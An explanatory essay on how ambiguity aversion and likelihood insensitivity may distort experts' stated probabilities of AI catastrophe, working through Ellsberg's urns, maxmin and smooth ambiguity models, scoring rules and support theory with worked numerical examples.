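# How ambiguity aversion may distort expert probabilities of AI catastrophe

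## What is ambiguity, and why does it matter for stated chances of AI catastrophe?

Researchers, company executives and forecasters often estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, informally called p(doom), for "probability of doom". They have very little evidence to base these estimates on. Decision theorists use "ambiguity" to mean uncertainty in which the probabilities themselves are unknown. They have known since the early 1960s that people treat ambiguity differently from known odds, such as those of a coin or a die, and this may have affected the published estimates.

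Those numbers differ widely. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A year earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert on a standing panel gave 2% by 2050.

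The three figures concern different events and time horizons. Hubinger meant the death of everyone within ten years. Amodei was answering a question about p(doom) and named neither an event nor a date. He gave the other 75% to things going "really, really well", which left no probability for outcomes in between. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Summaries tend to blur these differences. For example, the institute restated Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction within a few decades, which goes beyond the words Axios quoted.

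Still, differing definitions cannot explain the whole spread. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it will also have killed more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, so anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure should give the panel's question at least 10%. Hubinger and the median panellist therefore disagree by a factor of five or more. It is unclear whether Amodei disagrees with either of them.

Other insiders who spoke up that week gave no number. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the exchange, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The words "could" and "meaningful" are compatible with both a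 2% chance and a 40% chance.

Nobody seems to have measured how people who forecast AI catastrophe react to unknown odds. Economists and psychologists have studied this reaction in other settings, mostly with bets, and applying their findings to AI is an inference.

### Probability as what a bet reveals

A probability for an event that can happen only once cannot be a frequency. In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed that a degree of belief is the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it, so someone with a belief of 1/3 would be willing to bet at odds of two to one. Most economists have followed Ramsey in inferring beliefs from choices, which Moscati (2024) calls the indirect approach in *Ellsberg 1961*. A minority has preferred the direct approach, in which people hold beliefs before they make any choice and can identify them by introspection.

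In one version of the indirect approach, a researcher offers someone a choice between $100 if an event happens and $100 if they draw a winning ball from an urn of 100 balls, and tells them how many of the balls win. The researcher changes the number of winning balls until the person finds the two offers equally good. If that happens at 20 winning balls, the person values the bet on the event the same as a known 20% chance of $100, and 20% is called their matching probability for the event. This may differ from how likely they believe the event is.

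That step is safe only if the person's choices are consistent with a single set of probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a set of rules, or axioms, for choice under uncertainty. If a person's choices obey them, an observer can infer those probabilities from the choices. The economist Daniel Ellsberg looked for situations in which sensible people break the rules and, on reflection, still want to break them.

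### Ellsberg's urns

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in a proportion you aren't told, and Urn II holds 50 red and 50 black. You name a colour, draw one ball, and win $100 if the colour matches.

Ellsberg asked four questions about which bets people would prefer. Most people do not mind whether they bet on red or black from Urn I, or whether they bet on red or black from Urn II. But most would rather bet on red from Urn II than on red from Urn I, and most would also rather bet on black from Urn II than on black from Urn I.

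Suppose these choices do reveal probabilities. Preferring Urn II for red means

P(red from II) > P(red from I),

and preferring it for black means

P(black from II) > P(black from I).

Every ball is either red or black, so adding the two lines makes each side sum to 1 and gives the contradiction 1 > 1. No single probability for red in Urn I is consistent with these preferences. If the person puts it at 50%, they should have no preference between the urns. If they put it at 40%, black becomes 60% and they should prefer to bet on black from Urn I, but they don't. A small minority prefers Urn I for both colours, which reverses the inequalities and leads to the same contradiction.

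Ellsberg acknowledged that he gathered these answers informally, mostly from people at academic seminars. But the respondents knew the theory. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu followed the axioms, while Savage himself violated them. Millner, Calel and colleagues (2012) report in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* that as many as 80% of participants violated them in some later experiments. The reluctance also persists when people have a little evidence. After seeing a sample of four balls from Urn I, two red and two black, people would still pay much less to draw from it than from Urn II.

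A second example uses only one urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. But when the choice is between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow", many of the same people choose "black or yellow". Their preference flips even though yellow pays the same in both of these bets and so should make no difference. The chance of drawing black is unknown and could be anything from zero to two thirds. The range of probabilities that a person regards as possible for an event is called a belief interval.

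### Aversion and insensitivity

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for betting on known odds over unknown odds, whichever side of the event one bets on. The preference must hold for both sides, because someone who avoided Urn I only when betting on red might suspect that it holds few red balls.

Likelihood insensitivity, which is distinct from ambiguity aversion, means responding too little to differences in likelihood, so that answers bunch towards the middle. Economists call it a-insensitivity when ambiguity causes it. Aversion and insensitivity together make up a person's ambiguity attitude.

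An urn with balls of ten colours in unknown proportions shows how they come apart. Take people who think all ten colours equally likely, so that they believe a named colour has a 10% chance and "any other colour" 90%. Their matching probabilities might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Attitude | Named colour | Any other colour | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 90% | 100% | 80 points |
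| Aversion only | 5% | 85% | 90% | 80 points |
| Insensitivity only | 18% | 82% | 100% | 64 points |
| Both | 13% | 77% | 90% | 64 points |

Aversion lowers both answers without changing the gap between them. Insensitivity raises the low answer and lowers the high one without changing their sum. So a drift towards even odds is mainly insensitivity, although it is popularly called "ambiguity aversion". When an event is unlikely, aversion makes people less willing to bet on it, while insensitivity makes them more willing.

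The label "ambiguity aversion" has bothered Ellsberg too. Moscati quotes a 2011 comment in which Ellsberg said he had never thought of the phenomenon that way, and that preferring the unknown urn is no less reasonable than preferring the known one.

Experiments support the distinction between ambiguity aversion and a-insensitivity. *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* found both in the general population, and described a-insensitivity as a tendency to treat likelihoods as fifty-fifty. More insensitive people were less likely to own shares or a private business, while aversion was only weakly linked to owning shares. Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural)*, built a separate index for each component and found that time pressure increased insensitivity but not aversion, which suggests that they are different traits.

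Findings about unlikely events are the most relevant to AI catastrophe, at least for those who think catastrophe is unlikely. In *Ellsberg's Hidden Paradox*, Crockett, Izhakian and Jamison found that people were averse to ambiguity when a gain was likely but had a weak preference for it when the gain was unlikely, which aversion alone cannot explain. In *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes*, Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018) studied very unlikely events and found that most people gave them too much weight, but about a third behaved as if ambiguity hardly mattered to them. This variation is a reason not to correct every expert's probability by the same amount, even if we knew the right amount for the average person.

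### Why AI catastrophe is a strong case

Ambiguity is subjective, but Ellsberg listed outward signs of it: scanty, unreliable or conflicting information, expectations that differ widely between people, and low confidence in estimates. One of his examples was the results of research and development.

AI catastrophe shows all of these signs. There is no base rate, because nobody has built an AI more capable than humanity before. The mechanisms are in dispute. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, separates people using AI to make weapons from people losing control of AI, and evidence about one is little help in judging the other. Expectations also differ. Scribner reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99% and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10% to 20%, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely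 than a nuclear holocaust. Part of this spread comes from differing definitions, since some of them mean extinction by "doom" and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

Disagreement between people also does not show that any one of them is unsure, and someone who answers 99.99% does not sound unsure. Hinton is a better example of someone who is. After giving a range, he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Harford (2026) recounts in *The problem with P(doom)* that Hinton told the BBC 10% was "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Ellsberg had described this state of mind, in which a person uses all the available evidence to reach a best estimate and then questions how much that estimate is worth.

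A follower of Savage would say the second question doesn't matter, because an expert who can weigh the possible probabilities can average them into one, which is all a decision needs. That may well be the right way to decide, but it is advice about what people should do. A reader of p(doom) figures needs to know whether the expert reported a best estimate alone or one mixed with a reaction to how shaky it is. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) remarks that inside a laboratory a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. This is a journalist's interpretation, and nobody has tested it. If it is right, some of the published 10% figures mean something close to "I don't know, and it isn't negligible".

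### Four ways of asking

How far ambiguity attitude can get into an answer depends on how one asks for it.

A *plain question* ("What is the chance that...?") has no stakes. Hubinger and Amodei gave their figures in this form. Ambiguity aversion is a preference between bets, so without a bet there is no obvious way for it to affect the answer. Insensitivity can affect it, because a person who cannot tell 1% from 10% may settle on a number nearer the middle. An expert is also free to use the number to raise alarm or to calm it.

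A *scored forecast* is graded for accuracy, and under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who maximises their expected score does best by reporting the probability they believe. The best-known rule gives a report of *r* a penalty of (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and *r*² if it does not, so a forecaster who believes the chance is *p* minimises their expected penalty by reporting *r* = *p*. But a report of 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, and that certainty may appeal to a forecaster who distrusts their own odds. A forecast also can't be scored until the outcome is known. Harford notes that setting a deadline and waiting, the usual discipline of forecasting, is not wholly satisfactory when the forecast is the death of all humans.

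In a *bet*, a person chooses between a prize if the event happens and the same prize at known odds. Their matching probability is the known odds at which they find the two options equally attractive. It depends on both their belief and their attitude to ambiguity, so we can't separate the two using the matching probability for only one side of an event. Millner and colleagues asked climate scientists directly for their probabilities about future warming, then offered them bets at the values they had just named.

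*Willingness to pay for protection* is what a person would give up to be rid of a danger. It depends on how bad they think the loss would be as well as how likely they think it is. Ambiguity aversion raises this amount, whereas it lowers what people will pay for a chance to win. Suppose someone would pay $50 for a ticket that wins $100 if a red ball is drawn from Urn II, but only $40 for the same ticket on Urn I. If they instead had to hand over $100 when red came up, they might pay $50 to escape the obligation for Urn II and $60 for Urn I. If we read their Urn I prices as probabilities, the chance of drawing red is 40% in the first case and 60% in the second. Ellsberg observed that people facing ambiguity often act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates, without expecting the worst. One person may therefore be willing to pay more than another to prevent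 an AI catastrophe without thinking it more likely.

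## Does ambiguity aversion push a stated probability up, down or towards one half?

Someone who would pay $40 for a ticket on red from Urn I, and $60 to avoid having to pay out on red, seems to hold two probabilities for one event. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed a rule that produces both figures. Under this rule, a person with too little information to settle on one probability considers a set of them and values each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. Economists call this the maxmin rule and usually date it to 1989, when a journal published the paper.

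For a single event, the set is a belief interval that runs from a lowest probability *a* to a highest probability *b*. The value of an option *f* is

V(*f*) = the minimum of E*ₚ*[u(*f*)] over all *p* from *a* to *b*,

where u(*f*) is the utility of what the option pays and E*ₚ* is the average when the event has probability *p*. The urn prices fit an interval from 40% to 60%. A person who buys the ticket worries that red has only a 40% chance, and a person who must pay out on red worries that it has a 60% chance.

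Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from weaker axioms than the standard ones. The standard independence axiom requires that if you prefer *f* to *g*, you still prefer *f* when both are mixed with the same third option. They kept this requirement only for third options whose value doesn't depend on the uncertain event. They also assumed uncertainty aversion, which means that if two options are equally good, a mixture of the two is at least as good as either. For example, you could toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. This hedges against the unknown mix of colours, because you win half the time whatever the urn holds. A person who values a bet on either colour at 40 winning balls should therefore value the coin-toss bet at 50.

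Suppose an expert regards any chance of AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 20% as possible (an invented interval). An expert with no aversion to ambiguity would average over the interval, arriving at 10.05% if they gave its two ends equal weight. Ambiguity aversion, if it had any effect, would move the stated probability away from 10.05%.

### Bets and protection

Suppose the ambiguity-averse expert is offered a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, and that the money could be collected. In the worst case for the ticket holder, the chance of catastrophe is only 0.1%, so the expert values the ticket the same as a known 0.1% chance of $100. The matching probability is therefore *a*.

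A second ticket pays the same expert $100 if the catastrophe does not happen. The worst case is now the upper end of the interval, where catastrophe has a 20% chance and the ticket has an 80% chance of winning. Its matching probability is therefore 1 − *b*, or 80%. The two matching probabilities add up to 80.1%, which is 19.9 points short of 100%, and that gap is the width of the interval.

An analyst who offered only the first bet would record a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. An analyst who offered only the second, and subtracted the answer from 100%, would record 20%, even though the expert's beliefs are the same.

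Willingness to pay for protection also reflects the top of the interval. Suppose the catastrophe would cost the expert the equivalent of $1 million, and that they value money in proportion to its amount. Without protection, their worst-case expected loss is $200,000, so they would pay up to that much to remove the danger entirely. The neutral expert would pay up to $100,500.

This assumes the protection works. If it might do nothing, the worst case with protection is still a 20% chance of catastrophe, and the maxmin expert would pay nothing for it. People will pay more for a sure remedy when the danger is ambiguous, but they will pay less when the remedy's effects are ambiguous too. Most proposals for making AI safer have uncertain effects, so a small budget for them would not show that the people who set it think catastrophe is unlikely.

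Maxmin only partly matched how people behaved in two experiments on bets about stock indices, reported in Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*. Participants avoided ambiguity when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely, as maxmin predicts. But they sought ambiguity when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, which maxmin rules out.

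For an expert who thinks catastrophe is improbable, a ticket that pays out on catastrophe is an unlikely gain. If experts resemble those participants, their matching probability for this ticket would be higher than the probability they believe, not at the bottom of the interval. They would undervalue a ticket that pays out if there is no catastrophe, because it is a likely gain, and overpay for protection against catastrophe, because it guards against an unlikely loss. All three answers would make a rare catastrophe look more probable than the expert thinks. Ambiguity aversion alone cannot produce this pattern, but likelihood insensitivity can.

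### Scored forecasts

The best-known scoring rule is called the quadratic score. Written as a reward instead of a penalty, it pays 1 − (1 − *r*)² for a report of *r* if the event happens and 1 − *r*² if it does not. If the event has probability *p*, the expected score is

*p*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*²) = 1 − *r*² − *p*(1 − 2*r*).

A forecaster who believes in a single *p* reports it, but a maxmin forecaster first looks for the *p* in the interval that gives the lowest expected payoff. The last term determines which *p* that is.

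If *r* is below one half, 1 − 2*r* is positive, so the score falls as *p* rises. The worst case is therefore *p* = *b*, which gives the forecaster an expected score of 1 − *r*² − *b*(1 − 2*r*). Its slope in *r* is 2(*b* − *r*), so the forecaster gains by raising the report until it reaches *b*.

If *r* is above one half, the worst case is *p* = *a*. The slope is then 2(*a* − *r*), and the forecaster gains by lowering the report until it reaches *a*.

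The best report is therefore the point of the interval nearest to one half. If the whole interval is below one half, that point is *b*. If the whole interval is above one half, it is *a*. If the interval contains one half, the forecaster gains by moving towards one half from either side, and so reports exactly one half.

For the interval from 0.1% to 20%, that point is 20%. The expected scores show why:

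| Report | Expected score if the chance is 0.1% | Expected score if the chance is 20% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 10% | 0.989 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| 20% | 0.959 | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| 30% | 0.910 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

A higher report works like insurance because it does slightly worse if the true chance is 0.1% and better if it is 20%. Going above 20% doesn't help, because the report would then be too high even if the most pessimistic probability in the interval were correct.

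*Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs* (Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker, 2011) derives the pull towards 50% for a wide family of decision models that includes maxmin. Experiments with scoring rules often find that a large share of reports are exactly 50%, and Kothiyal and colleagues think it implausible that so many people hold exactly that belief. More likely, people with quite different beliefs all report 50%, in which case nobody can infer a person's belief from the report.

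The directions differ by format, and for scored forecasts they also depend on where the interval lies. The table gives the chance of catastrophe that an analyst would infer from three invented maxmin experts:

| Format | Interval 0.1% to 20% | Interval 5% to 60% | Interval 60% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on catastrophe | 0.1% | 5% | 60% |
| Bet on no catastrophe, subtracted from 100% | 20% | 60% | 99% |
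| Payment for sure protection | 20% | 60% | 99% |
| Quadratic score | 20% | 50% | 60% |

Scoring makes the optimist sound more worried and the pessimist less worried. The midpoints of the first and last intervals are about 69 points apart, but the scored reports are only 40 points apart. A forecasting exercise could therefore understate how much its participants disagree.

The logarithmic score gives the same answer, even though it penalises a confident mistake much more severely. A report of *r* scores ln *r* if the event happens and ln(1 − *r*) if it does not. Both scores are negative, and the first has no lower limit as *r* approaches zero. With the interval from 0.1% to 20%, a report of 0.1% has a worst expected penalty of 1.38, against 0.50 for a report of 20%.

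The best report is still *b*. The expected score, *p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*), again falls as *p* rises whenever *r* is below one half, so the forecaster treats *p* = *b* as the worst case. Someone who believes the probability is *b* maximizes their expected score by reporting *b*.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, gave a general reason for this. They treated the problem as a game in which Nature picks a probability from the set and the forecaster picks a report. Nature's best choice is the probability that leaves even a perfectly informed forecaster with the largest expected penalty. For the logarithmic score, that penalty is the Shannon entropy,

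H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*),

a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. It is about 0.008 at a chance of 0.1%, 0.50 at 20%, and 0.69 at its peak of one half. The forecaster's safest report is the probability in the set with the highest entropy.

For the quadratic score, the corresponding penalty is *p*(1 − *p*), which also peaks at one half and falls evenly on both sides, so the two scores agree. Grünwald and Dawid were careful not to recommend this way of forecasting, and pointed out that choosing the maximum-entropy distribution can conflict with the ordinary rule for updating on new evidence.

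These scores pull reports towards one half because they are symmetric, and a small change to the payments can shift the pull to a different probability. Suppose an organiser adds a fixed bonus *c* to the quadratic score if the catastrophe happens. The bonus does not depend on the report, so a neutral forecaster still reports what they believe. But the report that gives the same total whether or not the catastrophe happens is now (1 − *c*)/2 instead of one half, and a maxmin forecaster reports the point of the interval nearest to that.

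The expert whose interval runs from 0.1% to 20% reports 10% with a bonus of 0.8, 1% with a bonus of 0.98 and 0.1% with a bonus of 1. Kothiyal and colleagues proposed adding a constant like the bonus of 1, because it makes one outcome pay better at every report and so removes the pull towards the report where both outcomes pay the same.

Chambers (2008) proved a more general result in *Proper scoring rules for general decision models*. A maxmin forecaster who faces an ordinary proper scoring rule always reports some probability within their set, and for every probability in the set, some proper scoring rule would make them report it. So if such an expert reports 20% under a scoring rule, we can infer that they regard 20% as possible, but not that it is their best estimate. Chambers also proved that no scoring rule is proper for everyone who holds multiple probabilities in this way.

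### A gradual version

A maxmin forecaster ignores how plausible the ends of the interval are. An expert might be 95% confident that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% and think there is a 5% chance that it is 20%, which gives a weighted average of 1.1%. A maxmin forecaster with these beliefs would still report 20% under the quadratic score, which seems to give too much weight to a possibility they consider unlikely.

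Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that takes these weights into account:

V(*f*) = E*_μ*[φ(E*ₚ*[u(*f*)])].

The person works out the expected utility of an option for each probability they consider possible. They transform each result with a function φ and average the transformed results, using weights μ that express how plausible they find each probability. If φ is a straight line, they average the probabilities and are neutral to ambiguity. If φ is concave, so that it flattens out as expected utility rises, low expected utilities count for more than high ones and the person is averse to ambiguity.

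A convenient choice is φ(*x*) = −(1/α)e^(−α*x*), where a larger α means more aversion. The table applies it to an expert who gives equal weight to 0.1% and 20%, with the prize, the loss and the top score each worth one unit of utility:

| α | Bet on catastrophe | Bet on no catastrophe | Quadratic report | Payment for protection, as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 10.05% | 89.95% | 10.05% | 10.05% |
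| 5 | 7.7% | 87.6% | 13.5% | 12.4% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 83.4% | 18.5% | 16.6% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 80.7% | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| Infinite (maxmin) | 0.1% | 80% | 20% | 20% |

The shifts go in the same directions as before, but they are gradual. Klibanoff and colleagues showed that maxmin is the extreme case of infinite aversion. Moderate aversion also handles unlikely estimates more sensibly than maxmin does. With α = 5, the expert who gives only 5% weight to the 20% figure would report 2.5% under the quadratic score.

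The size of the reward affects reports in the smooth model but not under maxmin. In the smooth model with this φ, doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling α, so a forecaster who competes for a small reward should shift their report only slightly. A smooth forecaster whose average is below one half also moves towards 50% without reaching it, whereas maxmin forecasters whose intervals contain one half all report exactly 50%.

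There is some evidence that moderate aversion is more common. In *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets*, Schmidt (2019) let participants divide lottery tickets between an event and its opposite, at various odds. The events involved an Ellsberg urn, a stock index and another participant's choice in a game. A maxmin participant who divides the tickets at all should make their chance of winning the same whether or not the event happens. Only a small share of participants hedged that completely, but many hedged partially. The maxmin figures are therefore better read as limits than as predictions for a typical expert.

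Klibanoff and colleagues also objected that maxmin's set of probabilities can mix belief with attitude. If one expert behaves as though the interval were 0.1% to 20% and another as though it were 1% to 10%, the first may know less or may just be more cautious. We can insist that the interval contains only beliefs, but then we must assume that every expert is as averse to ambiguity as possible. The smooth model is meant to solve this by putting beliefs in μ and attitude in φ. Epstein (2010), in *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, used a thought experiment to question whether it separates the two. That dispute concerns the model's foundations and doesn't affect the arithmetic in the table.

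### When nothing is at stake

Most published probabilities of AI catastrophe are answers to direct questions, and for these the theory doesn't predict which way ambiguity aversion would push the answer. Under either rule, a person ranks options by what they pay, so if every answer pays nothing, 0.1%, 20% and 90% are equally good. Kothiyal and colleagues noted that a forecaster who is asked directly may have no clear incentive to answer truthfully, but such a forecaster may have no clear incentive to distort the answer either.

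One could conclude that ambiguity aversion cannot matter in surveys, and that if plain answers lean towards one half, something else must cause it, such as insensitivity or confusion about the question.

The usual reply is that experts do have something at stake even if nobody pays them, since they may care about being accurate. Pettigrew argued in *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference* that a person with no evidence who does not divide their belief equally over the possibilities risks more inaccuracy than they need to. His argument is about what people ought to believe, but it resembles the scoring result. With no evidence, the interval runs from 0% to 100%, which contains one half, and the safest report is 50%. An expert who fears being badly wrong might answer a survey as though it were a scored forecast.

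Experts may also care about their reputations, which one kind of error may damage more than the other. Suppose an expert loses λ(1 − *r*)² in standing if a catastrophe happens and *r*² if it does not. When λ is 9, missing a disaster is much worse for the expert than raising a false alarm. The neutral expert who believes 10.05% would then do best to say 50%, and the maxmin expert would say 69%. When λ is 1/9, a false alarm is much worse, and the two experts would say 1.2% and 2.7%.

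In both cases, ambiguity aversion raises the stated probability. But fearing an overstatement more than an understatement, or the reverse, has a larger effect, since it alone can turn a belief of 10% into an answer of 1.2% or 50%. An analyst who doesn't know how much the expert fears each error can't tell how much ambiguity aversion changed the answer.

A precautionary motive could also raise the stated probability. An expert may expect governments to spend on safety in proportion to the probability that experts state. An expert who wants governments to prepare for the worst case then has reason to state 20%, just as if the expert were buying the protection personally. Other motives lower the stated probability. A scientist who feels bound to claim no more risk than the evidence establishes would say 0.1%, as would the person who bets on catastrophe.

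Ambiguity aversion could affect an expert's answer to a plain request for a probability if the expert thinks they have something to lose by being wrong, but these hidden stakes make the theory much harder to test. A researcher who can assume any stakes they like after seeing the answer can explain a high number, a low number or 50%. To predict a direction, the researcher would need to find out beforehand what each expert thinks they stand to lose.

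## Why do the probabilities of separate scenarios fail to add up?

We can't tell from a single stated probability of AI catastrophe whether ambiguity distorted it. Several probabilities from the same expert are easier to check, because they should be additive. This means that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events should sum to the probability that one of them happens. Suppose an expert gives 5% to a catastrophe in which people use AI as a weapon, 5% to one in which people lose control of AI, and 7% to a catastrophe of either kind. If the two can't both happen, the last answer should be 10%, so we can tell that the answers are inconsistent without knowing the true chance of either catastrophe.

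### Imagining other odds

Einhorn and Hogarth (1983), in *Ambiguity and Uncertainty in Probabilistic Inference*, proposed a model of how people judge probabilities under ambiguity. It covers plain judgements as well as bets, so it makes predictions for surveys, where maxmin makes none. In the model, a person starts from an initial estimate *p*, called the anchor, and then imagines other values that the probability might have. The values above *p* pull the answer up by θ(1 − *p*), and the values below it pull the answer down by θ*p*^β. The judged probability is therefore

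S(*p*) = *p* + θ(1 − *p* − *p*^β).

Here θ is the amount of ambiguity, which is zero when the odds are known, and β is the person's attitude to it. If β is 1, the person gives equal weight to the values above and below the anchor. If β is less than 1, the person gives more weight to the values below it.

With β = 1 and θ = 0.2, an anchor of 1% becomes

0.01 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.01 − 0.01) = 0.206,

or 20.6%. Most of the values that the person can imagine lie above 1%, so the answer moves a long way up. An anchor of 99% moves down by the same amount, to 79.4%, and the two answers still sum to 100%.

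They don't in general. For an event and its complement, the sum is

S(*p*) + S(1 − *p*) = 1 + θ[1 − *p*^β − (1 − *p*)^β],

which equals 1 only if there is no ambiguity, if the anchor is 0 or 1, or if β = 1. With β = 0.5 and the same θ, the anchors of 1% and 99% become 18.8% and 79.3%, which is about two points short. Two anchors of 50% become 45.9% each, which is about eight points short. A β above 1 makes the sum too large.

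Einhorn and Hogarth tested the formula on 32 people who read about a hit-and-run accident. Some witnesses said the car was green and others said it was blue, and participants rated how likely it was to be one colour or the other. The anchor was the share of witnesses who reported the colour being rated. More witnesses should mean less ambiguity, so in this version the researchers divided θ by the number of witnesses.

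When two witnesses agreed on a colour, the average answer was 85%, and when twenty agreed it was 95%. Participants gave 63% to a colour reported by three out of four witnesses and 20% to a colour reported by one out of four, so these complementary answers summed to 83%. They gave 16% to a colour that neither of two witnesses had reported, but 12% to a colour that one out of nine had reported. The colour with one witness in its favour thus seemed less likely than the colour with none, because the larger group of witnesses left participants less room to imagine other possibilities.

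Part of this is reasonable. Witnesses make mistakes, so two reports of a blue car shouldn't rule out a green one, and an estimate closer to 50% than the raw share of witnesses may be better. But the car had to be green or blue, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%, and unreliable witnesses can't justify a sum of 83%.

The formula predicted the answers significantly better than the raw share of witnesses did for only 18 of the 32 participants. In a second experiment, the estimate of θ was 0.75 when the reports came from ordinary people trying to tell Coke from Pepsi and 0.25 when they came from experts investigating the cause of a fire. These values don't transfer to AI catastrophe, because there are no witnesses to count and the expert has to supply the anchor.

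### A straight line

When β = 1, the formula simplifies to S(*p*) = θ + (1 − 2θ)*p*, which is a straight line. Economists describe likelihood insensitivity with a more general line,

m = τ + σP, for P strictly between 0 and 1,

where P is the probability the person believes and m is their matching probability. An event the person considers impossible still gets 0 and a certain one still gets 1, so the line jumps at both ends. A slope σ below 1 means that the person is insensitive. In the example of the urn with ten colours, the person who was both averse and insensitive had τ = 0.05 and σ = 0.8. (Researchers can estimate both numbers from a set of bets.)

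Suppose an expert has τ = 0.125 and σ = 0.65, which are illustrative values, and believes that each of three mutually exclusive catastrophes has a 1% chance. If the expert's plain answers follow the same line as their bets, they will be:

| Event | Belief | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three catastrophes, asked about alone | 1% | 13.15% |
| The three answers added up | 3% | 39.45% |
| "Any of the three", asked as one question | 3% | 14.45% |
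| "None of the three" | 97% | 75.55% |

The separate answers add up to more than twice the answer for the union because the expert adds the constant τ three times instead of once. In general, the answers for *n* separate scenarios add up to (*n* − 1)τ more than the answer for their union. With these values, the answers for eight scenarios would add up to more than 100%, however unlikely each scenario was. The same expert's answers for an event and its complement add up to 2τ + σ, which is 90% here, less than the 100% they should total.

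An expert who believes the chance is 0.1% would report 12.6%, and one who believes it is 1% would report 13.15%. Both answers round to 13%, so the two experts would seem to agree even though their beliefs differ by a factor of ten.

These values are too large for many forecasters of AI risk. No answer on the line can be lower than τ, so an expert who answers 2%, like the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, can't have a τ above 2%. But a small τ still matters when the probabilities are small. With τ = 0.01 and σ = 0.9, an expert reports 1.9% for each catastrophe with a probability of 1%. The three answers add up to 5.7%, but the expert's answer for their union is 3.7%.

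One explanation for answers that follow such a line is that a person's belief interval is about as wide for an unlikely event as for a likely one. *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity* (Henkel, 2022) describes a standard model in which a person has a reference probability π but gives some weight ε to the possibility that it is completely wrong. Their belief interval then runs from (1 − ε)π to (1 − ε)π + ε. With ε = 0.35, a reference probability of 1% gives an interval from 0.65% to 35.65%, and one of 0.1% gives an interval from 0.065% to 35.065%. The intervals are almost the same, so any rule for choosing a number from them will give almost the same answer. A person who always chose the point 36% of the way up the interval would produce the answers in the table.

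A maxmin bettor uses the bottom of the interval, which would make τ zero. For τ to be positive, a person must give some weight to the top of the interval even when betting on the event. This fits Baillon and Bleichrodt's finding that people sought ambiguity when a gain was unlikely.

Henkel tested the link between intervals and insensitivity with bets on the weather. Participants gave a best guess for each event and said how precise they thought it was, which yielded a belief interval. Those with wider intervals were more insensitive in their bets, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.54. When Henkel moved the events further into the future, the people whose intervals widened most showed the largest increase in insensitivity. Ambiguity aversion was unrelated to the width of the intervals. If this holds for AI, insensitivity should be worse for catastrophes decades away than for next year's,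 though the weather is a much more familiar subject.

### Describing an event in parts

The probabilities of scenarios can also fail to add up for reasons that have nothing to do with ambiguity attitude. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. When a person judges A against an alternative B, the probability is

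P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Swapping A and B gives s(B) / [s(A) + s(B)], so the two judgements always sum to 1. But a description that lists the parts of an event usually has more support than one that doesn't, and the parts have still more support in total when people judge them one by one. Splitting up a description like this is called unpacking. As an invented example, suppose "an AI catastrophe" has 3 units of support against 97 for "no catastrophe", and each of three specific catastrophes has 2 units against 98 for everything else. The person would then answer 3% for the whole and 2% for each part, so the parts would sum to 6%.

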